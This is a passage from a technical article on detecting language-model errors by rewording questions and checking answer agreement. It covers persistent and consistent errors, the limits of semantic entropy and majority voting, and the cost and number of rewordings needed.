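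With ten rewordings and instructions that allowed only an answer, 62% of the wrong answers became right under at least one condition. Another 36% stayed wrong under all conditions, and for the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at least once. The 36% includes questions that got a different wrong answer each time, which agreement would detect, so the model gave the same false answer under every condition for at most 36% of the errors.

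Kim and colleagues also tested seven uncertainty-based detection methods, which used only the original question. These methods missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones, so persistent errors were not harder to detect. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know", only 4% of the errors remained persistent, and the model admitted uncertainty on 32%. The methods missed half of the errors that remained persistent.

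Even when rewording a question can correct a model's error, a majority vote across rewordings usually won't. For a typical question of this kind, only 17% of 30 rewordings produced the right answer from Gemma, and 13% from Llama. Low agreement among the answers can still warn the engineer that something is wrong.

Repeated sampling has the same weakness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors where all 15 answers sampled for one fixed question had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The number of these consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models got larger, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy detected the consistent errors with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The gap is partly due to how Tan and colleagues selected the consistent errors, which by definition had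 no disagreement. They did not reword the questions, which might have exposed some of these errors.

Stronger models also make consistent errors on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 students who drew 50 answers per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the runs, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but were no more accurate.

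The students wrote their own prompts, so the data also show whether errors persisted when the instructions changed. On 28% of all questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong with every student's prompt, though only two or three students tried each question on average. Part of the agreement came from the model's bias toward certain answer positions. For multiple-choice questions, an engineer should therefore also shuffle the options, which changes the prompt without changing the right answer.

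A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. But in Ding's study, the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

Comparisons with other signals are still too small to show which works best on hard questions. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among GPT-4.1-mini's samples correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but the uncertainty in both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

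### Cost and number of rewordings

With five rewordings, SPUQ takes seven language model calls per question: one to write the rewordings, one to answer the original and five to answer the rewordings. Temperature scaling takes one call. Yang and colleagues' method takes about 20 if the model writes each of the ten rewordings separately. Grouping free-text answers takes extra computation, although a much smaller model can do it. Six answers form 15 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes 30 runs.

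In SPUQ, the improvement in calibration levelled off at about five rewordings. Yang and colleagues also found the best Brier score at about five. With more, ECE and AUROC kept improving, but accuracy slipped. Kim and colleagues needed about ten rewordings before their classification of errors largely matched the one based on 30.

With five rewordings and an agreement of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.18. An engineer can use five rewordings to pick out doubtful answers, but a difference between 0.6 and 0.8 could easily be sampling error.
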